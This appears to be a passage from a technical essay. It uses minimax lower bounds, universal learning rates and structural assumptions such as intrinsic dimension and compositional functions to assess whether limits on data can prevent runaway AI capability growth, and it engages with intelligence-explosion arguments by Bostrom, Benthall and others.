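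The cap disappears if the amount of data becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling of the data takes a year, the next half a year, the next a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years, and since each one raises the cap by 0.21, the cap is infinite by the end. So the floor can't rule out a runaway by itself, because the cap also depends on how fast the supply of data grows.

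We can make this precise, using a result that Jafari and colleagues prove elsewhere in their paper. For convenience, measure capability by J, which is 1 divided by the excess risk, so that halving the error doubles J. The floor says that J is at most D^r/c. Now suppose that data arrive at a rate of at most some constant times J^m, because more capable systems can collect more. Combining the two, D grows no faster than a constant times D^(r·m). The no-blow-up theorem of Jafari and colleagues, applied to D instead of capability, then says that D stays finite at all times if r·m ≤ 1. So J stays finite too, and a blow-up requires

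r·m > 1.

For a runaway, each halving of the error has to raise the rate of data collection by a factor of more than 2^(1/r), the same factor by which it raises the amount of data needed. This factor is about ten for r = 0.3 and 64 for r = 1/6, so a harder problem, which has a smaller r, makes a runaway less likely.

The algorithmic terms q and γξ drop out of the condition because a minimax bound holds for every method. In this respect, a floor is stronger than Jafari and colleagues claim. In their model, algorithmic feedback alone produces a blow-up whenever q + γξ exceeds 1, even if every resource is held fixed. If capability means low excess risk and the floor applies, this is impossible, because no algorithm can reduce excess risk below c·D^(-r) with a fixed amount of data.

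The same is true of the example with p = 0.9, where the amount of data was proportional to capability and the model predicted endless growth. If a learner starts at J = 1 with an error ten times the floor, the floor requires J ≤ 10·J^0.3, which fails once J exceeds about 27. Growth must stop there unless data begin to grow faster than capability.

A minimax lower bound holds only for a fixed class of problems and a fixed kind of data, so it doesn't apply to a system that moves on to new tasks.

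Much of the paper doesn't depend on the faulty step. The theorems about blow-up are sound, and Jafari and colleagues also derive ceilings from electrical power, cooling and bandwidth. These ceilings rule out blow-up as long as the direct effect of capability on its own growth is at most proportional (q ≤ 1 in the model) and each bit of computation can add only a limited amount of capability. In another result, limits on borrowing keep an AI company's capital from growing faster than exponentially, and its data can grow no faster than its capital. Together with a floor on error, this would keep minus the logarithm of the excess risk from growing faster than linearly in the long run. This conclusion is less secure than it looks, though, because the bound on capital assumes that profit depends only on capital, and a more capable AI would presumably earn more from the same capital.

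### The choice of a capability scale

Jafari and colleagues define capability on a slightly different scale. For each task in a benchmark, they take minus the logarithm of L/L*, where L is the total loss and L* is its irreducible part, and then average over tasks. If L* is a true floor, L/L* can never fall below 1, so capability has a maximum. With a current loss of 2.0 and an irreducible loss of 1.7, for example, capability can rise by at most log(2.0/1.7), or 0.16 units. Infinite capability is then impossible by definition, whatever the exponents are. Using L − L* instead of L/L* removes the maximum, and may be what they intended, since they describe their unit as a reduction in excess loss.

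The choice of scale also affects what a given history looks like. If excess risk follows the floor, the same supply of data gives:

| Growth of the data | −log(excess risk) | 1/(excess risk) |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount each year | grows as r·log t | grows as t^r |
| The same percentage each year | grows along a straight line | grows exponentially |
| Infinite at a finite date | infinite at that date | infinite at that date |

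Jafari and colleagues state that no monotone rescaling of the losses changes their elasticities. The middle row is a counterexample, since p is 0 for the straight line and 1 for the exponential.

Whether p exceeds 1 also depends on how capability is measured. Suppose capability I grows with elasticity p = 0.5, so that I is proportional to the square of time. If someone else measures the same system by exp(I), its elasticity is 1 + 0.5/I, which is always above 1 and equals 1.1 when I is 5. Neither quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Yet Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from a few years of benchmark results and treating values above 1 as evidence for a singular regime. Two observers who did this with these two measures would reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

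Progress that blows up on one scale also blows up on another, provided the new scale also runs to infinity. Statements about the error also hold whatever the scale, such as how much data a given excess risk requires, or that collection must speed up by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each halving of the error. Whether progress is "linear", "exponential" or "accelerating" depends on the scale, so anyone using these words has to say which scale they mean.

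*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) explains that the evaluation organisation METR stopped relying on accuracy because it can't exceed 100% and so can't show whether growth is exponential. METR instead introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that a difficulty scale fitted only to AI results can be shifted or stretched without fitting them any worse, and that the key idea of METR's method is to tie the scale to human time.

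A simple model relates this measure to excess risk. Suppose an AI fails at each step of a task with a small probability, independently of the other steps. With a failure rate of 1% per step, it completes half of all 69-step tasks, and with a rate of 0.5%, half of all 138-step tasks. The time horizon is then inversely proportional to the failure rate. If the failure rate is proportional to the excess risk, the right-hand column of the table applies, and the time horizon can grow exponentially when the amount of data does. Real failures are surely not independent, so the model is only a rough guide. But it shows that a cap of "at most linear growth" on the logarithmic scale may be much less restrictive than it seems.

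### Benthall's argument about prediction

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) had earlier reached a similar conclusion without using any rates. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine able to improve itself might undergo an "intelligence explosion". In Bostrom's model, how fast intelligence grows equals the effort spent improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall observes that if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear, which corresponds to p falling from 1 to 0 in the later model.

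Benthall then asks how recalcitrant prediction is, since getting better at almost anything involves predicting better. He considers an ideal reasoner that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes' rule. Its calculations can become more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its prior by reasoning, because the prior is by definition whatever it believes before seeing evidence. The remaining way to improve is to get better data. Benthall sees no upper limit there, but lists the recalcitrance as "Unknown" because it depends on the environment. He infers that a system can't get far by rewriting its own algorithms and would need hardware and data from outside, but concedes that the argument is not decisive.

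A minimax lower bound partly determines how much more data a learner needs to keep improving. If the bound falls as n^(-r), where n is the number of examples, a learner whose error matches the bound needs 2^(1/r) times as much data for each further halving of its error. This factor doesn't depend on how hard each example is to obtain.

The best reply to Benthall came in a discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* on the forum LessWrong. One commenter objected that Benthall had shown only that improvement must stop somewhere. What matters is the range near human intelligence, and a limit far above that range would not prevent an explosion within it. Another added that recalcitrance would have to rise at least linearly in the range of interest, for which Benthall had given little support. (This asks slightly too much. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance rises as its square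 root, growth is already quadratic instead of exponential.)

I think the first objection is right — and it applies equally to floors.

 

The floor constrains a learner only when the learner gets close to it, so its effect on the speed of progress depends a good deal on how far above it current systems are. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that there are real limits to prediction but sees no reason to think that humans are near them. The evidence comes from a forecasting tournament on world events. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and lower is better, the best amateurs scored 0.25 after the first year and the other participants 0.37. The best amateurs also did better than professional analysts who had access to classified information. Since the amateurs predicted better from less data, the analysts can't have been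 at the floor. The tournament doesn't show how far the best amateurs were from it.

For AI systems, the corresponding question is how little data a better algorithm would need. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that software progress is largely a matter of getting the same capability from less computation and less data, and that runaway progress in AI research therefore doesn't need a growing supply of data. Humans show that much greater efficiency is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The teenager has also spent years watching the world move, so the comparison with a program that starts from nothing is not quite fair, but it does suggest that the minimum amount of data needed to learn to drive with such a background is small.

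A minimax bound limits progress in data efficiency. Better algorithms can substitute for data when error is far above the floor, but not when it is close to it. Forethought concedes that it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training language models has improved over time, so the remaining room for improvement is also uncertain.

The distinction also matters for Forethought's argument about acceleration. Once AI surpasses human experts, it can no longer draw on their work for better training data, and each step of progress becomes harder. Forethought expects this handicap to be about the same at every step. If successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on, they might now take 18, 9 and 4.5. The whole series would then take 36 months instead of 24, but progress would still accelerate. But if a floor binds, with r = 0.3 and data that double every year, each halving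 of the error takes 3.3 years no matter how good the researchers are, so the halvings would not accelerate.

Others doubt that efficiency can replace data even now. In the Transformer news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, former AI governance researcher Tom Reed argues that much of the knowledge needed for AI research is tacit or depends on studies that nobody has run yet. Even a more efficient learner can't learn from records that don't exist. Reed expects collecting such data to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. His argument is about the rate at which data arrive, which the condition r·m > 1 depends on.

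*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, offers some support for Benthall's claim that the information has to come from outside. It reports that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that almost all new systems for refining a model's answers rely on some outside signal. But that signal often comes from running a program or a formal solver, which can take a fraction of a second, so needing outside information doesn't necessarily make improvement slow.

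A cap on the speed of progress, then, requires a premise about time. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) provides one by assuming that every hypothesis needs a test and that intelligence doesn't shorten the test. In Luuk's model, an agent picks the most productive hypothesis with some probability and otherwise picks at random. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis can be at most ten times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. In simulations where a test took 100 times as long in the physical world as in a digital one, even the agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

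These results follow quite directly from the assumptions. The agent tests one hypothesis at a time, but an experimenter might run many tests at once or design one that settles several questions. Luuk also makes an exception for purely digital domains, where tests can be fast and run in parallel. Much of machine-learning research is digital, so the premise about time is weakest for the research that would drive runaway progress.

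## Worst-case bounds and the learning curve of one real task

A minimax lower bound holds at every sample size n, but the function that makes it hold can differ from one n to the next. For example, among functions with one input and a limit on slope, the hardest to learn from a thousand examples have bumps 0.1 wide, and the hardest to learn from a million have bumps 0.01 wide. The functions with wider bumps are easy to learn from a million examples, because the learner has about 100,000 examples for each of the ten bumps and almost never mistakes whether a bump goes up or down.

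A company that trains a language model observes the learning curve on one task, and that task doesn't change to a new worst case whenever the company buys more data. Whether the minimax exponent also limits how fast this curve can fall depends on the function class.

### Fast curves under a slow envelope

Suppose that a fraction p of all fields carry a visible fungus that always ruins the crop. The agronomist doesn't know this, and predicts a good harvest everywhere until the records include an infected field. After n records, the expected error rate is

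p·(1 − p)^n,

the share of infected fields times the probability that none has turned up yet. For any fixed p, this falls exponentially. With p = 0.1, it is below 0.000003 after 100 records.

At each n, however, some other p gives a much larger error. The error is largest at p = 1/(n+1), where it is about 0.37/n. The worst infection rate is therefore about 1% after 100 records, with an error of 0.0037, and about 0.01% after 10,000 records, with an error of 0.000037. On a graph with one curve for each p, every curve falls exponentially, but their upper edge, or envelope, falls only as 1/n.

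A worst-case rate describes the upper envelope of many learning curves, one for each possible source of data. In *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues point out that engineers don't measure this. An engineer plots a learning curve by training on larger and larger samples from one source. To observe the worst-case rate, the engineer would have to repeat this for many sources and keep only the largest error at each sample size.

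Bousquet and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A method learns a class at the uniform rate R(n) if its error is at most C·R(n) on every problem, with the same constant C for all of them. It learns the class at the universal rate R(n) if its error on each problem P is at most C_P·R(c_P·n), where the constants C_P and c_P may depend on P. In the fungus example, the uniform rate is 1/n and the universal rate is exponential.

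### Three universal rates

Bousquet and colleagues prove that, for classification without noise, any class with at least three functions has a best universal rate that is exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

Finite classes can be learned at the exponential rate. Suppose a class contains a thousand classifiers, each either perfect or wrong on at least 1% of inputs, and a learner picks any classifier that agrees with all n examples. A given bad classifier labels all n correctly with probability at most 0.99^n, so the probability that any bad one does is at most 1,000 × 0.99^n. This bound is about 0.04 after 1,000 examples and 0.000002 after 2,000. The second thousand examples reduce it by a factor of about 23,000, whereas they would only halve an error proportional to 1/n.

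The error in learning a threshold on the real line falls as 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the label is "yes" for inputs at or above an unknown threshold t. After n examples, t must lie between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes". Each is about 1/n away from t on average, and their midpoint misses t by about 1/(2n) on average.

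Some thresholds are easier to learn than others. A learner could guess whichever fraction in the gap has the smallest denominator. It finds t = 1/2 exactly once it has seen one example of each label, and t = 3/7 once the gap is narrower than 1/49. The learner's error falls exponentially whenever t is a fraction. But fractions make up a negligible part of the numbers between 0 and 1, and for most other values of t its error falls no faster than 1/n.

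The exponential rate is possible for a class exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. Such a tree can be described as a guessing game. An opponent names an input, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent always replies that the guess was wrong. The opponent may continue as long as some function in the class agrees with all the replies so far. The class has an infinite Littlestone tree if the opponent can choose inputs so that the game never ends, whatever the learner guesses.

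For thresholds on the real line, the opponent can name 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on forever, because there is always another number in between. If the threshold must be a whole number, the learner can guess "no" on the first question. If that question was about 20, the reply leaves only thresholds up to 20, so the game must end. Whole-number thresholds therefore have the exponential rate.

A harder game separates 1/n rates from arbitrarily slow ones. The opponent now names one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on. Whatever labels the inputs receive, some function in the class must match all the labels so far. If the opponent can keep this up forever, the class requires arbitrarily slow rates.

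The theorem allows the inputs to have any distribution, whereas the regression bounds assumed that the inputs fill a cube evenly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out exponents such as 1/6 for evenly spread inputs.

Uniform and universal rates can differ enormously. *Strong minimax lower bounds for learning* (Antos and Lugosi, 1997) illustrates this with the class of all finite sets of numbers, where a number is labeled "yes" if it belongs to the set. If a learner answers "yes" only for numbers it has already seen with that label, its error falls exponentially on any one set. But no method has a uniform rate over the whole class, because for every n there are sets so large that n examples cover almost none of their members.

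But "exponential" describes only the end of such a curve. If the set has a billion equally likely members and nothing else occurs, this learner's error is still 0.999 after a million examples and becomes small only after several billion. A universal rate does not specify the constants, so a company with a limited budget may never reach the part of the curve that the rate describes.

### Choosing among rules that fit the data

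The learners that achieve the best universal rates can be quite elaborate. A more common approach is empirical risk minimization, which picks a member of the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples, or none if there is no noise. Often many members fit all the examples, and Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, study the worst possible choice among them. They find four possible rates, compared with three for the best learners.

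| Labelling rules in the class | Best universal rate | Worst choice among rules that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list | exponential | exponential |
| "Yes" from some whole number upwards | exponential | 1/n |
| "Yes" for exactly one whole number | exponential | log(n)/n |
| "Yes" on one side of a line in the plane | 1/n | log(n)/n |
| "Yes" for at least half of one block, where block i has 2^i members | exponential | arbitrarily slow |

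In the third row, suppose the one "yes" number practically never occurs. A sensible learner sees only "no" labels, so it predicts "no" everywhere. But a learner restricted to members of the class must label some number "yes", and a bad one picks the most common number it hasn't seen. If there are about n/log(n) equally common numbers, n examples are only just enough to include them all, so this learner's error is about log(n)/n.

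The arbitrarily slow case occurs exactly when the class has infinite VC dimension, meaning that it can label arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way. In the last row, the bad learner can label the unseen members of a large block "yes" and be wrong about all of them. A sensible learner again predicts "no" until a "yes" appears in its data. For very flexible models such as neural networks, the rate can therefore depend heavily on which formula the training procedure selects from the many that fit the data.

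### Noisy labels

Universal rates can be fast even when the data are noisy. In *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) study regression with squared error, where the learner has a list of M candidate functions and tries to match the best one. With n records, the best uniform guarantee is of order log(M)/n. Picking the function with the smallest error on the records guarantees only about √(log(M)/n), because at each n there are problems where the leading candidates are too close to tell apart with n records. With 1,000 functions and 10,000 records, these rates are about 0.0007 and 0.026.

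On any one problem, though, the differences between the candidates are fixed, so the simple rule picks a best function with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. A method called Q-aggregation, which averages the candidates' predictions and accounts for how much they disagree, achieves both guarantees for a finite list. For countably infinite lists, Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that a learner must trade one guarantee against the other.

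*On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) finds both fast and slow learning curves in a pricing problem. A seller knows how much each of n earlier buyers was willing to pay and must choose one price for the next buyer. If these amounts are discrete, such as whole cents, and an optimal price exists, the lost revenue can fall almost exponentially as n grows. The standard worst-case proofs for this problem use buyers with only two possible valuations, and each of those cases, taken individually, has an exponential curve.

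If valuations can be any number up to some maximum, the best method's loss falls faster than 1/√n on every fixed distribution. But no method can guarantee any particular faster rate, because for each such rate, some fixed distribution keeps the loss above it, up to constants, at infinitely many sample sizes. So here the envelope describes the individual learning curves quite well.

### When one fixed problem is as hard as the class

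A strong minimax lower bound is a sequence a_n such that every learning method has some problem, the same for all n, on which its error is at least a_n for infinitely many n. Antos and Lugosi prove such a bound for k separate line segments, each with its own threshold. For any ε > 0, every method has a fixed problem on which its error exceeds (1 − ε)·k/(2n) infinitely often. Guessing the midpoint on each segment gives an error of about k/(2n), so the constant in the bound can't be improved.

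The same lower bound holds for many other classes with k parameters, including half-spaces in k dimensions. It also holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of m on-off units and d inputs, where k = m·d.

Ordinary minimax proofs average the error over randomly drawn problems, and may use a different distribution of problems for each n. Antos and Lugosi draw the thresholds once, before n starts to grow. The average could still come from a few very bad draws, and from different ones at each n, in which case the bound would again describe an envelope. To rule this out, they show that no draw is more than about four times as bad as the average in the part of the error they count, so some draws must keep returning to the average level as n grows.

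*Lower bounds on the rate of convergence of nonparametric regression estimates* (Antos, Györfi and Kohler, 2000) studies the same question for regression. For smoothness classes, a single function can be nearly as hard to learn as the whole class, because one function can contain bumps of every size. To build such a function, we divide the cube into regions, give region j a share 0.6/j² of the volume, fill it with bumps sized for 2^j examples, and give each bump a random sign. The shares add up to slightly less than 1.

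After n = 2^j examples, the signs in region j are still uncertain, and they contribute about n^(-r)·0.6/j² to the excess risk. Since j is the logarithm of n to base 2, the excess risk on this one function is at least of order

n^(-r)/(log n)².

For almost every choice of signs, this holds at all sufficiently large n, whatever the method. The squared logarithm is about 400 at a million examples, so this lower bound is much lower than the minimax one, but it has the same exponent.

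Caponnetto and De Vito, in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, call a bound of this type an individual lower rate and prove one for a broad family of regression problems. They too find minimax rates not completely satisfactory for learning, because the bad distribution could change with the number of examples.

Changing the order of the quantifiers therefore gives no general way to avoid the exponent r for smooth functions. But a function is this hard to learn only if it has detail at every scale, and many functions in the class don't. *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur and Rakhlin, 2021) discusses convex functions with a limited slope. With four inputs, the minimax rate for the whole class is n^(-1/2). If the true function consists of only a few flat pieces, ordinary least squares over all convex functions learns it at a rate of about 1/n, with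 no prior information that it is simple.

With eight inputs, the exponent is 1/3 for the class and about 1/2 for functions with a few flat pieces. Least squares still learns the simple functions faster, but it no longer reaches the 1/n rate because it searches such a large class. More generally, Kur and Rakhlin prove that for convex classes of bounded functions, with inputs fixed in advance, the richness of the whole class sets a lower bound on the error of least squares for every true function, however simple.

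### How hard a typical function is

Even if some fixed functions are as hard as the class, they might be rare. Whether they are depends on how one draws functions at random. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which adds up finer and finer wave patterns, each multiplied by an independent, normally distributed coefficient. If the i-th coefficient has variance

λ_i = i^(-1-2s/d),

the resulting functions have, on average over the cube, every degree of smoothness below s but not s itself. So they match the class with smoothness s almost exactly.

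Suppose that the noise has variance 1. The best possible estimate of the i-th coefficient from n records then has an average squared error of 1/(1/λ_i + n), the same formula as for the average yield of a wheat variety. This is about 1/n when λ_i is much larger than 1/n, and about λ_i when it is much smaller. There are about n^(d/(2s+d)) coefficients of the larger kind, and their errors add up to

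n^(d/(2s+d)) · 1/n = n^(-2s/(2s+d)).

The errors of the smaller coefficients add up to the same order. Placing the records at random inputs instead of ideal ones can only make the average error larger.

So the error for an average function from this process has the same exponent as the error for the worst function in the class. With ten inputs, smoothness 1 and a million examples, the learner has to estimate about 100,000 coefficients, as many as there were cells in the bump construction. Since the error comes from so many independent coefficients, it is close to the average for nearly every function drawn.

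This makes the worst-case exponent typical, but only for functions drawn this way. A Gaussian process of this kind puts fine detail equally in all ten directions. If the random functions depended on only two inputs, the exponent would be 1/2 instead of 1/6. A calculation that assumes a prior can't show which kind of function a real task resembles.

### Problems without any structure

Bach's proof uses the least structured prior, in which a separate coin toss fixes the label of each kind of input. Under this prior, no method can beat guessing on unseen inputs, which is the simplest no-free-lunch theorem. *Statistical inverse learning problems with random observations* (Abhishake, Helin and Mücke, 2023) uses the same name for the related fact that convergence can be extremely slow unless one restricts the possible distributions.

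If the coin-toss problem has a finite number of kinds of input, a learner's expected error eventually becomes small. With a million equally likely kinds, it is still almost one half after a thousand examples, but only about 0.00002 after ten million. Learning stays slow only if there are infinitely many kinds, rarer and rarer. Suppose block j contains 1,000^j equally likely kinds of input, with a total probability of 1/(j(j+1)). After a million examples, a learner has seen all of the first block but almost nothing of the third and later ones, and its error rate is about 0.24. It is still 0.16 after a billion examples and 0.12 after a trillion.

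If the blocks grow faster, the error falls even more slowly. This idea underlies the slow-rate theorem for classification in *Slow Rates of Convergence* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996). *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions* (Györfi, 2018) states the corresponding result for regression. Without restrictions, no positive exponent r holds for every problem, so Jafari and colleagues are right that r can be arbitrarily small.

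But these theorems concern what a method can guarantee without assumptions, and real data are clearly not the product of coin tosses. An ordinary compression program reduces a long English text by more than half, which would practically never happen if every bit came from a coin toss. Of all possible files of a given length, any given program can shrink fewer than one in 10^29 by 100 bits or more, because there are too few files that short for each original to compress to a different one.

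Compression rules out the coin tosses but doesn't determine r. A smooth random function has similar values at nearby points, so a long table of them would also compress well, yet the exponent with ten inputs and smoothness 1 is only 1/6. To justify a larger r, one has to name a more specific structure and show that a learner can exploit it.

Without assumptions, one also cannot tell from the data how much there is left to learn. Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (2003) prove that any estimate of the irreducible loss also converges arbitrarily slowly for some distribution. In the problem with the blocks, increasing the number of examples from a trillion to a quadrillion lowers the error only from 0.12 to 0.10. Someone who saw that part of the curve might well conclude that about a tenth of the labels were unpredictable, although a perfect predictor exists.

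## Structure that raises the exponent, and whether neural networks can use it

For functions of 100 inputs with a limited slope, the decay exponent r is only 1/51. Assuming more structure rules out some of these functions. A method's worst-case error over the remaining functions can't exceed its worst-case error over the original class, so the minimax risk falls or stays the same, and r is often much larger. But the smaller class has its own minimax lower bound, which no method can beat.

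The equation n·ε² = M(ε) determines how far structure lowers the error floor. Here M(ε) is the metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of functions that can be distinguished at resolution ε. With 100 inputs and only a limit on slope, M(ε) is of order ε^(-100). A structure that reduces it to order ε^(-2) raises the exponent r to 1/2.

### Inputs near a low-dimensional surface

Suppose the agronomist now has 100 sensors in each field, but all their readings depend on just three quantities, such as altitude, distance from the river and depth of soil. Every field's readings then lie on a three-dimensional surface inside the 100-dimensional cube, so only the values of f on this surface matter. The surface has room for about h^(-3) bumps of width h, compared with h^(-100) in the whole cube. With smoothness s, the exponent therefore becomes 2s/(2s + d*), where d* is the intrinsic dimension,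 here three.

A nearest-neighbour average achieves this exponent for s = 1 without any information about the surface. To predict the yield at x, it averages the k records most similar to x. A ball of radius R on the surface contains about n·R^(d*) records, so the k nearest lie within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d*). With a limit on slope, the squared error is then at most about

(k/n)^(2/d*) + σ²/k.

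The best k is proportional to n^(2/(2+d*)), which gives an excess risk of order n^(-2/(2+d*)). Neither expression contains the number of sensors. With a million records spread over a surface of volume 1, the best k is about 250, and the nearest 250 records lie within about 0.04 of x. If the readings filled the cube, the nearest of the million records would be about 3 from x, not much closer than a typical record at 4.

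*k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) proves a result of this kind for a dimension that can vary across the input space. This dimension measures how quickly the share of records in a ball grows with the ball's radius. The same method can therefore learn quickly for some kinds of input and slowly for others. *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds* (2007) studies the window method with polynomials under a similar assumption, that each small patch of inputs is a smoothly bent copy of a d*-dimensional ball.

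The shape of the surface matters too. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) assumes that the surface doesn't curve too sharply or almost touch itself. Otherwise two fields could have nearly the same readings but lie far apart on the surface, and a record from one would help little in predicting the other.

Nakada and Imaizumi (2019) extend the idea to deep networks in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Some later constructions build the network from separate maps for the patches of the surface, so the designer has to know d* beforehand. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) points this out and instead uses nearest-neighbour distances, which adjust to d* automatically.

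Text and images also seem to vary in far fewer directions than they have raw variables, but they presumably don't lie exactly on a surface. *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression* considers normally distributed inputs that vary in every direction, with variances that shrink from one direction to the next. If the variances shrink exponentially, the effective dimension for n examples is of order √(log n). If the unknown constant is 1, the dimension is 3.7 at a million examples and 5.3 at a trillion. With smoothness 1, the exponents are then 0.35 and 0.28, so the learning curve flattens as finer variations begin to matter. If the variances shrink only as a power law, the effective dimension can grow as a small power of n, and networks avoid the curse of dimensionality only at moderate sample sizes.

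### Functions built from simple parts

Engineers often build complicated systems from modules that each depend on only a few quantities. Bauer and Kohler (2019) model a class of functions on such systems in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*. Schmidt-Hieber (2017) proves upper and lower bounds for a similar class in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*.

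Suppose a function of 100 variables works like a knockout tournament. Two-variable functions combine the inputs in pairs, then other two-variable functions combine the results, and so on until one number is left. This takes 99 functions in seven rounds. Each function has a limited slope, so s = 1.

For one such function, M(ε) is of order ε^(-2). For all 99 together, it is at most 99 times as large, up to constants, because the slope limits bound how much an error in one function can grow on its way to the final output. Solving n·ε² = M(ε) then gives r = 1/2, compared with 1/51 without the tree. No method can guarantee a better exponent, because r is already 1/2 for the class of all two-variable functions with a limited slope. The tree includes every function in that class, since 98 of its functions can each pass on one of their inputs unchanged, leaving the remaining one free.

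In general, a part with K inputs and smoothness p contributes an error of order n^(-2p/(2p+K)), and the largest of these errors sets the rate. A single part with ten inputs and smoothness 1 would lower r for the whole tree to 1/6, however simple the other parts are. Schmidt-Hieber's proof uses networks in which most weights are zero. *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network* (2020) proves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for ordinary networks in which every unit is connected to all units of the previous layer.

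A part with many inputs does not lower the exponent r if it is smooth enough. For example, f could be an additive model that sums 100 functions of one variable each. The final part has 100 inputs but only adds them, and addition has bounded derivatives of every order. If the one-variable functions have smoothness 1, r is 2/3, the same as for a single function of one variable with that smoothness.

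Rough parts are a bigger problem, because they magnify errors from the parts before them. A function of smoothness 1/2 can turn a change of 0.0001 in its input into a change of 0.01 in its output. In Schmidt-Hieber's formula, a part's effective smoothness is its own smoothness multiplied by that of every later part with smoothness below 1. In a full tournament of 128 variables where every part has smoothness 1/2, the effective smoothness in the first of the seven rounds is (1/2)^7, or 1/128. The exponent is then 1/129, the same as for unstructured functions of 128 variables with smoothness 1/2.

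Even with limited slopes, the constant can be large. If each function in the tree can double an error in its input, an error in the first round can grow up to 64-fold by the end, and its square up to 4,096-fold. Schmidt-Hieber notes that deep learning does better than other methods only on large samples, and suggests that its fast rates may come with large constants. But in simulations by Bauer and Kohler, networks outperformed other nonparametric methods when the function had many inputs and the assumed structure.

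### Averages of ridge functions

A ridge function varies in only one direction, like a sheet of corrugated iron. It has the form φ(θ·x − b), where θ is a list of d weights, b is a shift and φ is a function of one variable. In a neural network with a single hidden layer, each hidden unit computes a ridge function, and the network's output is a weighted sum of these functions.

In the early 1990s, Andrew Barron showed that some functions of many variables are easy to approximate in this way. Suppose f is a weighted average of infinitely many ridge functions with values between −1 and 1. We draw m of them at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and take their plain average. The expected squared distance between this average and f is at most 1/m for any number of variables d, for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

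The m functions have about m·d adjustable numbers, and estimating these from n records adds an error of about m·d/n, apart from a logarithm. The sum

1/m + m·d/n

is smallest at m = √(n/d), where it equals 2√(d/n). With 100 inputs and a million examples, this means about 100 ridge functions and an error of about 0.02, ignoring constants. The number of inputs affects the size of the error but not the exponent, which is 1/2.

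The best possible exponent is only slightly better than 1/2. Klusowski and Barron (2017), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Ridge Combinations Including Neural Nets*, report an upper bound with exponent 1/2 + 1/(2(d+1)) and a lower bound with exponent 1/2 + 1/(d+2), where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the best possible exponent is between 0.505 and 0.510. They also prove lower bounds with exponent 1/2 for ridge functions made from sine waves. When there are more inputs than examples, the best upper bound they mention has an exponent of only 1/3, so it doesn't match the lower bound.

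*How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?* (Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer, 2024) extends the lower bound to the case where the true function is itself a deep network, with a limit on the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The minimax risk is at least of order √(log(d)/n), which matches known upper bounds. Increasing the number of inputs, d, from 100 to 10,000 raises this lower bound by a factor of only 1.4. The exponent r is 1/2, compared with 1 for linear regression, so Golestaneh and colleagues conclude that deep learning needs more data than linear regression. But an exponent of 1/2 is still much better than 1/51.

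These rates depend on a strong assumption, Barron's condition, which limits the strength of a function's high-frequency waves. Bauer and Kohler remark that it basically requires functions to become smoother as d grows. Somewhat more than d/2 bounded derivatives are enough to satisfy it, but for functions that smooth, Barron's rate is hardly an improvement, because Stone's formula 2s/(2s+d) already gives 1/2 when s = d/2. Barron's rate improves on Stone's for functions such as a single sharp fold in an unknown direction, which have few derivatives but still belong to Barron's class.

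Logarithmic factors can also hide the effect of dimension. Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning in Besov and mixed smooth*, considers functions whose mixed derivatives are limited. A mixed derivative measures, for example, how much the effect of rain on crop yield changes with temperature. The exponent is 2s/(2s+1), the same as for a single input, but the bound also contains a power of log n that grows with d. With ten inputs and smoothness 1, that power is 6 even in the most favourable case. Suzuki's second bound for the same case doesn't have this factor, but its exponent is only 0.45. Ignoring constants, the first bound is smaller only beyond about 10^59 examples.

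The table compares assumptions about a function of 100 variables, all with smoothness 1 where smoothness applies.

| Assumption | Decay exponent r | Data needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limited slope only | 1/51 | 2 × 10^15 times |
| Inputs on a three-dimensional surface | 2/5 | 5.7 times |
| Tree of two-variable functions | 1/2 | 4 times |
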